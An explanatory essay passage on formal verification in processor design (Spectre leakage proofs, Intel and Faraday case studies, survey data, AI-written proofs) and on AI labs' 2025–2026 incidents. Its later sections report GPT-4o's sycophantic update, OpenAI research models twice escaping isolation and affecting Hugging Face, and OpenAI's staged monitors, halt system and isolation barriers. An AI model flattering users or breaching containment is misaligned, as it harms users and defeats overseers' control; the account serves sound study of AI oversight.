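Dong, Wang and colleagues, in *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design* (2026), proved a property closer to the one Spectre had violated: if a program would never read a secret when run in order, speculative execution must not leak that secret either. They had noticed that most of the model checking went into facts about how BOOM works that had little to do with leaks, so they replaced many of BOOM's modules with stand-ins. For most of these, the proof used only the fact that two copies of a module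 give the same outputs if they have always received the same inputs. This is true of any such circuit, so it needed no separate proof.

An unmodified BOOM would have failed, so Dong and colleagues added a defence that holds back speculatively loaded data until the load is certain to commit. They designed it to be easy to verify, but it increased running times on the smallest standard version of BOOM by 28 percent on average. A less restrictive defence increased them by 22.7 percent, but Dong and colleagues could verify it only on a cut-down processor, and only by assuming several facts they had not proved.

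Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, used a theorem prover instead and proved correct results and safe timing together. Their processor is small, but it includes branch prediction and interrupts, which are signals that make it stop and run other code. They could not complete the proof until they fixed a gap in the contract. A program can set the address the processor jumps to after an interrupt, and that address affects timing, but the contract had not listed it as something that might leak.

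| Work | Design | What the proof covers | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Six in-order processors with two or three pipeline stages | All leaks through the times at which instructions finish | 3 to 45 hours each |
| *H-Houdini* | Largest BOOM | Programs limited to safe instructions | Over 3 hours |
| Dong and colleagues | Largest BOOM | Programs limited to safe instructions | 15 minutes |
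| Dong and colleagues | Largest BOOM with the slower defence | Secrets that only speculative execution would read | 2 hours 51 minutes |
| Lau and colleagues | Processor with four pipeline stages | Correct results and all cycle-by-cycle timing | Proof built by hand |

These results are impressive, but they leave out much of the memory system. Dong and colleagues treated data from memory as an outside input, and Lau and colleagues assumed that the memory's timing never depends on the data it stores. A complete BOOM core also has only about as many stored bits as a single Intel execution cluster, which has hundreds of thousands according to Bar Kama and Kaivola.

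Language models may reduce the human effort. In *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model suggests how to split a proof about leaks into easier parts, and a conventional solver checks each part, so a bad suggestion can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. On nine test cases, the method made the solver up to 603 times faster and completed two proofs that had timed out after 12 hours. The cases included the small Ibex processor but only one control block derived from BOOM.

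### What did not change

Nobody appears to have proved that a complete commercial processor from Intel or AMD satisfies a leakage contract. Outsiders cannot see the designs, and Reineke thinks they are probably too complex for even the companies to use current methods. Intel and AMD still publish their instruction sets as prose and pseudocode. Researchers have written several formal versions, but neither company has adopted one.

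Researchers therefore test finished chips instead. They run a program with two sets of data that should look the same under a contract, then check whether the chip behaves differently. Reineke credits such tests with finding several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the same idea to designs before they are manufactured.

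Arm and Intel have added modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. These modes changed the specification by adding a guarantee about timing. But they were meant for cryptography, where timing leaks were a problem long before Spectre, and they do not rule out leaks through speculative execution.

Two later attacks, Foreshadow and ZombieLoad, became part of the lawsuits against Intel. GoFetch, published in 2024, attacks constant-time cryptographic programs through a prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it. Lau and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that people were still discovering new kinds of attack despite years of countermeasures. Their proof rules out both known and unknown leaks, but only those that occur through differences in timing from one clock cycle to the next. An attacker who measured the chip's power consumption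 could still learn information that is not in the contract.

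## How widely proof is used in chip design and what has limited it

About a third of chip projects use formal property checking, in which engineers write properties of a design and a tool, usually a model checker, tries to prove them. The figure comes from a survey that Wilson Research Group runs every two years for Siemens, which sells verification tools. In 2022 the share was 35 percent, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. That year, 32 percent of projects used automatic checks, where the tool writes the properties itself. The two groups probably overlap heavily. In 2012, when Siemens first asked about automatic checks, only about 5 percent of participants used them without also writing their own properties, according to Siemens' *Part 11*.

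Automatic checks suit questions that come up on almost every chip. Hogan (2016), in *Jim Hogan on how "this is not your father's formal verification"*, gives the example of registers that software reads and writes by address. A large design may have thousands, and the hardware can easily stop matching the file that lists their addresses. The tool reads the design and the file, writes a property for each register, and tests whether the register is at its listed address. Other automatic checks look for simple deadlocks or wrong connections between blocks.

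These automatic checks spread faster than hand-written properties because they need less expertise. Siemens reported that their use rose by 62 percent between 2012 and 2014, while property checking grew only slightly. Over the decade to 2022, Siemens' *Part 9* puts growth at 6 percent a year for automatic checks and 4.2 percent for property checking. Property checking was much more common on designs with over 10 million gates. *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (Murphy, 2024) attributes about half of all reported use to automatic checks. It is hard to tell from the survey figures how much each project proved, since a project can count as a user whether it proved a few properties of one block or verified a whole floating-point unit.

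Equivalence checking is far more common. UT Austin's lecture slides *Equivalence Checking* call it the formal technique that industry uses most, and Tom Anderson writes in *11 Myths About Formal Verification* that almost every chip team uses formal tools in some way. The Wilson surveys can't confirm this, because their question about property checking has excluded equivalence checking since 2012. Before then, some participants had probably confused the two, so the earlier figures for property checking, 19 percent in 2007 and 29 percent in 2010, are unreliable. Almost every digital design goes through synthesis, the automatic translation of RTL into gates, and *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence Boosting the Design Confidence* describes checking the result as the most common use of equivalence checking.

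Equivalence checking avoids two of the main difficulties of proof. Nobody has to write a specification, because the RTL serves as one. And according to Hogan, an investor in the industry, synthesis for ordinary chips leaves the registers unchanged, so the tool only has to compare the logic between them, not explore sequences of states. Hogan dates the commercial success of equivalence checking from 1997, when the toolmaker Verplex was founded. Engineers distrusted the tools at first but came to rely on them because they worked.

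### Why so few chips work first time

In the 2026 survey, only 5 percent of chip respondents reported first-silicon success, meaning that the chip could go into production without a respin.

| Survey | First-silicon success | How Wilson found participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26% | Industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
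| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, from Siemens' training site, reports that the rate stayed between 30 and 33 percent from 2010 to 2020, apart from the dip in 2018. The later fall looks dramatic, but part of it may come from a change in who answered. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that Wilson recruited from industry lists until 2022, including the site's own members. Since 2024 it has used a company that supplies survey participants and screens them for relevant experience. This seems to have brought in more people with responsibility for whole systems, who may know of respins that a specialist on one block would not. (The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) itself still described industry lists, so Siemens' accounts conflict.)

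The change of method cannot explain the drop from 14.4 to 5 percent, because both surveys recruited participants in the same way. The 5 percent represents only 16 of the 320 participants in the 2026 survey who worked on chips other than FPGAs, which can be reprogrammed after manufacture, but a fall this large is unlikely to be chance. The mix of projects could still have contributed. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports particularly strong participation from people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design.

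None of this shows that proof failed, because a respin counts against a project whatever caused it. In 2022 the leading causes after logic faults were analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield, and proof of the RTL would miss most of these. Even on projects that use property checking, engineers usually apply it only to selected blocks. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that a product can fail even when every property passes, because hardware, firmware and power management interact in ways nobody specified.

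Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, writes in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that the survey does not establish any single cause. By the same reasoning, it doesn't show that proof helped. Showing that would require comparing similar projects with and without proof, which the published summaries don't do.

### What holds proof back

Because of state explosion, a tool that works well on one block may fail on a larger one. Murphy gives the example of checking for deadlocks, which is easy enough to automate for a single state machine (a circuit that steps through a fixed set of states), harder for several interacting ones, and harder still for a network that connects all the blocks on a chip. Murphy suspects that unless people simplify the design by hand, current methods can't handle proofs that span several subsystems or depend on what the software does.

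According to Hsieh and colleagues, even a search limited to a set number of clock cycles often stalls after tens or hundreds of cycles. A 1 GHz chip runs 100 cycles in a ten-millionth of a second.

Simulation is also slow. Kaivola and colleagues report that a full-chip simulation of the Core i7 ran at only 2 to 3 cycles per second. But simulation always produces some results, and doubling the computing power roughly doubles the number of cycles simulated. A proof attempt can take weeks of an engineer's time and end with no answer, which makes it much riskier to include in a project plan.

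Specifications are often missing or wrong. On the Core i7, Intel's engineers could start from two volumes of manuals for the instructions that programmers see. They had more trouble with internal operations that had no counterpart in the manuals and often lacked precise documentation. The manuals could also mislead them by leaving part of a result undefined when existing software relied on the chip returning a particular value there. Wrong specifications accounted for three of the five faults that the Core i7 proofs missed.

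This problem extends well beyond Intel. Foster reports in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* that engineers and managers often complain of specifications that are changing, incorrect or incomplete, although design errors caused more of the functional faults. Murphy mentions that Axiomise, which sells formal verification services, found a mistake in a published version of the specification for RISC-V, an open instruction set. A wrong specification also harms testing, because tests compare the chip with some statement of what it should do. But a team that adds proof usually has to write a second, more exact specification, which takes time and can introduce new mistakes.

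Few engineers have the skills that formal verification requires. An Intel verifier had to understand both the design and the proof tools. According to Kaivola and colleagues, the two hardest tasks were working out why a binary decision diagram had grown too large and finding the invariants that a proof needed, and both were "still something of a black art". Murphy thinks that successful companies keep formal verification in separate teams because few people could switch between it and simulation every day and still excel at both. Many companies hire consultants for their hardest proofs. Murphy's article came from a conversation with the head of Axiomise, which sells such help, but Intel's experience also suggests that the skills are scarce.

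The general supply of engineers is also tight. Foster found that demand for verification engineers grew by 6.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2020, more than twice as fast as demand for designers. On processor projects it isn't unusual to have five verification engineers for every designer.

Partly for these reasons, proofs often arrive after the design team needs them. Kaivola and colleagues quote a common complaint at Intel that "FV [formal verification] is usually late". Verifiers who first have to solve a research problem can't reliably predict when they will finish. They may also have to write everything from scratch, while the simulation team reuses tests from earlier chips. Intel responded by collecting "recipes", strategies that had already worked on a certain kind of circuit. A verifier could then choose a recipe or warn the project early that nobody knew how hard the problem would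 be. Most projects have little slack. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, a toolmaker's summary of the 2024 survey, says that 75 percent of chip projects were behind schedule.

Designs also keep changing while the proof is under way. Designers at Intel optimised their code by relying on conditions they expected to hold in the rest of the chip, often until the code was "almost wrong". A proof then has to state all those conditions, and a change elsewhere can make one of them false. Simpler code is easier to verify but can make a chip slower, as it did at AT&T in the 1980s. Kaivola and colleagues say that formal verification has often had little influence on how Intel's designers work.

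### Four ways to combine proof with testing

Kaivola and colleagues argue that proof also spread slowly because of how projects combined it with testing. They describe four possibilities.

A team can prove that an algorithm or protocol is correct before anyone writes the RTL. There is nothing to simulate at that stage, so the only other way to check the design is for people to read and discuss it. Intel's early attempts at this kind of proof were very encouraging.

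More often, Intel added proof to a full programme of testing. If the testers do their job well, they find most of the faults and get most of the credit. The remaining faults tend to be in obscure parts of the design, which only a very thorough proof will reach. Formal work therefore looks like a poor investment, because a small amount finds nothing new and a large amount finds only a few faults. On the Pentium 4, for example, formal verification accounted for only just over 1 percent of the logged faults.

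As a result, projects kept proof for areas where an escaped fault would be visible and costly enough to justify the expense. This probably best explains why the Pentium recall influenced Intel for so long. The recall convinced managers that floating-point arithmetic was one of those areas, though it did not make proof cheaper or better at finding faults. Kaivola and colleagues mention one exception to the poor returns. SAT solvers that searched for faults within a limited number of cycles were very successful in the areas where Intel tried them.

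Proving some parts of a block and testing the others saves little or no money, because the tests that exercise the proved parts still have to run. Testers hope that random tests aimed at the situations on their list will also reach situations nobody listed. Suppose a block contains an adder and a queue, and the team proves that the adder is correct. If it then stops running tests that exercise the adder, it also loses whatever those tests happened to reveal about the queue. This argument may be slightly too strong, since Intel did reduce testing on the Core 2 in areas that proofs covered.

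The last option is to replace most of the testing with proof, as Intel did for the Core i7's execution cluster. Kaivola and colleagues write that proof must then work on blocks of the same size as simulation does, cover everything the tests would have covered, fit in with the simulation of the surrounding blocks, and keep up with changes to the design. Intel could meet these conditions because it had spent a decade building up proofs and experience. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for years of proof that saved hardly any testing before it could expect the same benefit.

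### Faraday's memory controller

Faraday Technology, a chip design company in Taiwan, started using formal verification after a fault reached one of its manufactured chips. Hsieh and colleagues describe the fault, which was in a DDR3 memory controller. A DDR3 memory chip is divided into banks, and each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. To open another row, the controller first closes the current one with a "precharge" command. After a write, Faraday's controller had to wait at least 11 clock cycles before precharging the same bank, but in the lab it sometimes waited only 7.

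The team had tested the design extensively with random simulation, but missed the fault because it occurred only after an unusual sequence of commands. The sequence included four consecutive writes to different banks, then a write to a fifth bank that arrived when the command queue was empty, and then a command for a different row in one of the first four banks.

Engineers wrote a property saying that no precharge may follow a write to the same bank within 11 cycles, and let the tool choose the write, the bank and everything that came before. To shrink the search, they disabled four of the controller's eight main data interfaces and ignored one of its two identical memory outputs. The controller takes thousands of cycles to initialise, far more than the tool could search, so they started the search from an initialised state copied from an existing simulation.

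The search still stalled at 22 cycles, and the engineers estimated that the fault needed 25 to 30. They got past this with "goal-posting", which splits a long search into shorter ones. The tool first looked for any way to open a row, which took 8 cycles. It then started a new search from that state and found the forbidden precharge 30 cycles later. This took less than an hour, although that probably doesn't include the time the engineers spent experimenting with the set-up.

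Goal-posting is good for finding faults but cannot prove there are none, because the second search starts from only one of the many states the first could have reached. When the team later ran the tool on just the block containing the fault, it reproduced two more known problems, one in minutes and one in an hour and a half. It also checked the corrections, proving one fully and the other up to a limited number of cycles.

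Faraday then used formal verification on three blocks in later projects.

| Block | Simulation | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's bus interface | 30 working days | 10 working days |
| Interrupt controller | 20 working days | 9 working days |
| Ethernet controller | No test environment | 7 working days |

In the interrupt controller, the tool found a case the team had not considered. If the sender paused in the middle of a write, the address advanced but the data did not, so the data went to the wrong place. The Ethernet controller had already hung in the lab, and engineers had needed many days to trace the cause. Formal verification reproduced that fault and confirmed that the fix worked.

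The savings of roughly half to two-thirds are less certain than they look in the table. The simulation figures are the number of days until the tests met their coverage targets, while the formal figures are the number of days until the tool proved a chosen list of properties, which may have been a smaller job. Two of the account's three authors also worked for Mentor Graphics, which sold the tool.

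Faraday changed its verification practice after a failure much less dramatic than Intel's. The fault gave its engineers a reason to try formal verification, and they continued with it because it worked on their own design within a few attempts. They kept simulation as their main method.

### Intel's graphics group

Intel's graphics group had no comparable failure to react to. It began by reviewing how Intel used formal verification, and found that experts worked in small areas and covered only a small part of the designs suited to it. KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues give three reasons in *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*: designers were afraid of the method, managers could not see how a proof was progressing, and verifiers struggled to show that their work was worth the cost.

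To make formal verification less daunting, a central team wrote a graphical program that set up the tools automatically. The team also supplied ready-made properties for common circuits, such as arbiters, which decide which of several requests to serve next. It trained 85 engineers over two weeks, and each part of the design had a local expert to answer questions.

The team dealt with the progress problem by dividing each proof into stages. For one arbiter, engineers first allowed only two of the four requesters, then three, then all four, and finally switched on the circuits used for testing the manufactured chip. Managers could follow these stages week by week, and a design could not pass a project milestone until its formal work was complete. Because the RTL kept changing, scripts reran the finished proofs regularly, for example every two weeks.

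The engineers found more than 80 faults in 12 weeks (the paper gives 82, 84 and "85+" in different places), although they started after simulation had passed a major milestone. One fault was in an arbiter with three requesters and two output ports. Requester 1 could use only port A, requester 3 could use only port B, and requester 2 could use either. If the ports became free alternately while all three were waiting, the arbiter always gave port A to requester 2 and port B to requester 3, so requester 1 waited forever. Another fault appeared only when a 32-bit counter reached a particular value above two billion and a certain sequence of four inputs followed. If the counter goes up by one per clock cycle, a full-chip simulation running at a few cycles per second would take decades to reach that value.

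This may not contradict the claim that proof finds few new faults when a team adds it to testing, because simulation had not finished and might have caught some of the faults later. The group also counted easy faults, such as typing errors. And designers often wrote the properties themselves, knowing where their own blocks might go wrong. That would have been harder when only specialists could use the tools.

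KiranKumar and colleagues report a return from proof 220 times that from simulation, but this figure needs more caution. They counted the faults found per unit of engineering and computing cost, then weighted each fault by how long simulation would probably have taken to find it, based on data from earlier projects. Simulation might need years to find some of these faults, so a few could greatly affect the result. Simulation had also already found many of the easier faults, so its returns were bound to be low by then. The group acknowledges that sceptics might call the comparison biased.

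The number did help win support for formal verification inside Intel. Managers backed the programme, and many designers included formal verification in their plans for later projects. Some designers remained reluctant, and the central team still had to step in when a proof would not finish.

### Properties and proofs written by AI

Most chip teams now use some form of AI. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 percent of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey said they had gone beyond trials, but only 9 percent described AI as broadly integrated into their verification. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI. The leading uses were finding the causes of faults, writing tests and analysing coverage. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, reports that the main toolmakers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all sell AI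 agents for chip design, and that the companies' older tools still check the agents' work.

Language models can write properties from a description of the design, which would help engineers who lack the skill or time. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) tested this on collections of small designs. The tool could prove 2.3 times as large a share of its properties as of those from AssertionForge, an earlier AI system. On a set of 23 designs, its properties achieved 2.54 times the formal coverage of a baseline method. (Formal coverage measures how much of the design the properties actually check.)

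A high proof rate can be misleading. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that a property can be provable because it is too weak, passes trivially, or is based on an LLM's misinterpretation of the specification. A better test is to put deliberate faults into a correct design and see whether the properties fail.

Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025), in *Formal that "Floats" High*, used this test at the chipmaker Infineon while verifying an open-source floating-point adder against a simpler reference version. The comparison exposed two real faults. In one, the adder did not check which number was larger when both had the same exponent. After correcting the design, Mohanty and colleagues deliberately inserted eight faults, including a wrong rounding rule, and their properties detected all eight.

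A group of AI agents also wrote properties for the same adder. One agent planned the work, others wrote and criticised the properties, and another ran the proof tool and looked for gaps in coverage. If the agents could not agree on a correct property after a set number of attempts, an engineer clarified what the design was meant to do. The AI-written properties worked best with this guidance and with the reference version to compare against. The adder was fairly easy to check because it stores no data between clock cycles, so the tool had no sequence of states to explore.

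AI can also correct the faults that a model checker finds. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to the RTL of RISC-V processors and a model checker tests them against a set of properties. It repaired up to 98 percent of single-line faults and 93 percent of multi-line faults. A repair is only as trustworthy as the properties, since a change could satisfy all of them and still break something else.

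Theorem proving may benefit more, because its main burden has always been human work. *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates existing RTL into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and uses a language model to suggest intermediate lemmas. AMD's translator converted RTL into ACL2 around 1999, but people had to find the lemmas. *CircuitProver* (2026) combines AI agents with a library of reusable circuit proofs.

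The most ambitious result so far is *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026). It proves that a design whose cores execute instructions out of order never does anything that a much simpler, in-order model would not allow. The proof holds for any number of cores and any size of buffer. A model checker that explores the states of one design at a time would have to start again for each combination and would soon run out of memory.

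AI agents based on Claude and Codex wrote most of the proof. They could freely change the invariants and lemmas, because a mistake there could only make the proof fail, not alter the final theorem. Finding invariants is one of the two tasks that Intel's engineers called a black art in 2009. The agents needed permission to change the hardware design or the specification, and the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand for one extension of the specification. The agents also found a mistake in the out-of-order core's specification. They gave examples where the specification allowed behaviour that the in-order model ruled out, and proposed the correct fix.

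## What AI labs changed after their own costly incidents, 2025–2026

AI labs have had costly incidents since 2025, but none of the cases described here led a lab to adopt formal proof. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responded to its incidents with more tests, stricter rules for releasing models and much closer monitoring. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, more than the charge Intel took for the Pentium flaw. The settlement did little to change how labs check their models, because no model had malfunctioned.

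### The flattering version of ChatGPT, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this behaviour a possible danger to mental health.

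The fault came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked useful on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

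OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it. The automatic tests and a trial of the new version with a small number of users both looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial instead. It judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had helped cause the problem. The Pentium's built-in test of its division table had a similar weakness.

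By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so users did not have to install or return anything, which made the repair even easier than a microcode update.

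OpenAI has not published what the GPT‑4o sycophancy episode cost. The direct expense was probably small. Any harm fell on users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody seems to have measured that harm.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and list known limitations even for minor updates. Its most important promise was that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the measurable results looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for such problems to track progress, while the tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users.

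### Anthropic's copyright settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is about three times Intel's $475 million charge, or one and a half times after adjusting for inflation. Authors had sued the company for downloading millions of pirated books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup had ruled that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally, but not on pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

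Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. According to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026), another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people or groups have appealed.

Anthropic is paying about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 works, as *Federal Judge Approves Landmark $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* reports. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists four scheduled payments, from October 2025 to September 2027.

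The dispute was about where the books came from, so neither better tests of Claude nor a proof about the model would have prevented this loss. A proof would not have helped with the ageing transistor in Intel's 6-series chipset either. Anthropic could have avoided the claim by buying the books. Alsup's ruling gives every AI company a lasting reason to do that, but not to change how it checks its models.

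### OpenAI's first pause, August 2026

In July 2026 the isolation around OpenAI's research models failed during an internal test. The resulting breach affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services.

OpenAI first stopped using its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced a larger step in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

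Another reason was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that predates the breach and sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, after internal tests, the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

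OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. The company had an interest in making the changes look planned. Still, the Astra decision followed from a test result and a rule written in advance, so OpenAI might have slowed down that August even without the breach.

The published costs are small compared with Intel's. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the breach. The higher figure is about 1.5 percent of the Pentium charge, adjusted for inflation. But the estimate leaves out engineers' time and the delay to research, and OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had come at "great cost".

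OpenAI also has to keep paying for monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. If the company keeps monitoring at this level, the total could easily exceed the cost of the investigation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass this expense directly to customers. Hugging Face and the other affected services presumably had costs too, but no figures are public.

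### What the new monitoring does

Before the breach, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at or above a certain capability level used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose.

The system works in stages so that the most resource-intensive checks run only when necessary. Simple detectors monitor the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated checks, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the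 work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

This monitoring, like the assertions chipmakers check during simulation, can catch a violation but cannot show that none will occur later. OpenAI's detectors also have to recognise behaviour that is hard to define, whereas a chip's assertion either holds or fails. Forlini adds that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims.

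Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not follow its example. Anthropic says its safeguards already prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing the release of some models or giving them to selected partners first, but neither was stopping development.

### The second pause and the rules of November

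About a month later, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitoring detected another failure of isolation. The dates come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the company's later rules.

The September incident gives some evidence of how well the August changes worked. The monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had begun its security response only on the day after an internal service failed. But in September staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work, much longer than the August rule allowed unless the alert fell below the highest priority. The isolation, which OpenAI had also strengthened in August, failed again.

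OpenAI responded by adding two independent layers of protection against unauthorised internet access. It has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that it stops the output automatically if the control system fails. The halt takes place in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it doesn't depend on a stop function in the researcher's own program. The system shortens only the time between the decision and the halt, so the model may keep running while staff decide whether an alert is serious.

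OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one.

| Stage | Use | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and experiments in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use the model for ordinary work | Training for good behaviour, automatic blocking, monitoring |
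| Public release | Customers use the model | Training for good behaviour, automatic blocking, later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation during research. It now trains its most capable models behind three barriers. One limits what the model can do, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the last cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers.

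Internal use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions and how easily staff could detect misbehaviour. With these rules, OpenAI partly keeps the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode, since a model's behaviour can now delay its internal use as well as its release. But the rules focus on behaviour much more dangerous than flattery, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a disagreeable or sycophantic personality has ever delayed a launch.

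The company has also committed to investigating safeguard failures, even when they cause no harm, and to disclosing them where possible. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Intel made a similar but more definite commitment when it promised to update its public errata lists monthly.

The November rules were only a few weeks old in early December, so it is too early to say whether they will last. The August rules needed strengthening within two months. So far OpenAI has tightened its controls after each incident and has not abandoned them since training resumed.

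### Deadlines for companies without a loss

Some of the pressure on labs came from new laws rather than a particular incident. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union. The framework drew on precautions OpenAI already had, so the laws may have changed the company's documentation more than its practices.

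In December the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes the meeting where officials discussed the deadlines with the companies. The accord that the companies had signed with the White House in September contained no dates.

Each company has pledged to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.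 A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract before any auditing has been done.

The summer's incidents may have made the companies more willing to agree to this, but the same dates apply to all six, whether or not they had suffered a comparable failure. In chip verification, by contrast, each company mostly decided for itself how much to spend on proof.

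### Tests and monitoring, but no proof

The table sorts the changes by kind. It leaves out the copyright settlement, which concerned how Anthropic obtained books.

| Kind of change | OpenAI after the GPT-4o update | OpenAI after the 2026 incidents | White House deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | Sycophancy tests, early trials with volunteers | Constant attacks on its own isolation, tests of behaviour before internal use | None specified |
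| Release rules | Bad behaviour can block a launch | Safety review before each stage | None specified |
| Monitoring | No new system | All research and internal use of the most capable models | Internal safety team |
| Outside review | None | Independent reports on the July breach | Outside auditor |
| Proof | None | None | None |

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote the independent reports. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models before release, but it already used external testers in 2025, so this was not a response to the 2026 incidents.

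OpenAI came closest to proof with its proposal for safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, and that these documents should ideally become safety cases.

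A safety case can include a proof, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a developer claims that a model in training cannot reach the internet. The developer might cite three barriers in the network, thousands of simulated attacks that failed, and a monitor that would detect a successful one. The failed attacks are useful evidence, but another attack might still succeed. Formal verification would have to show that no sequence of actions allowed by a mathematical model of the network leads to a connection.

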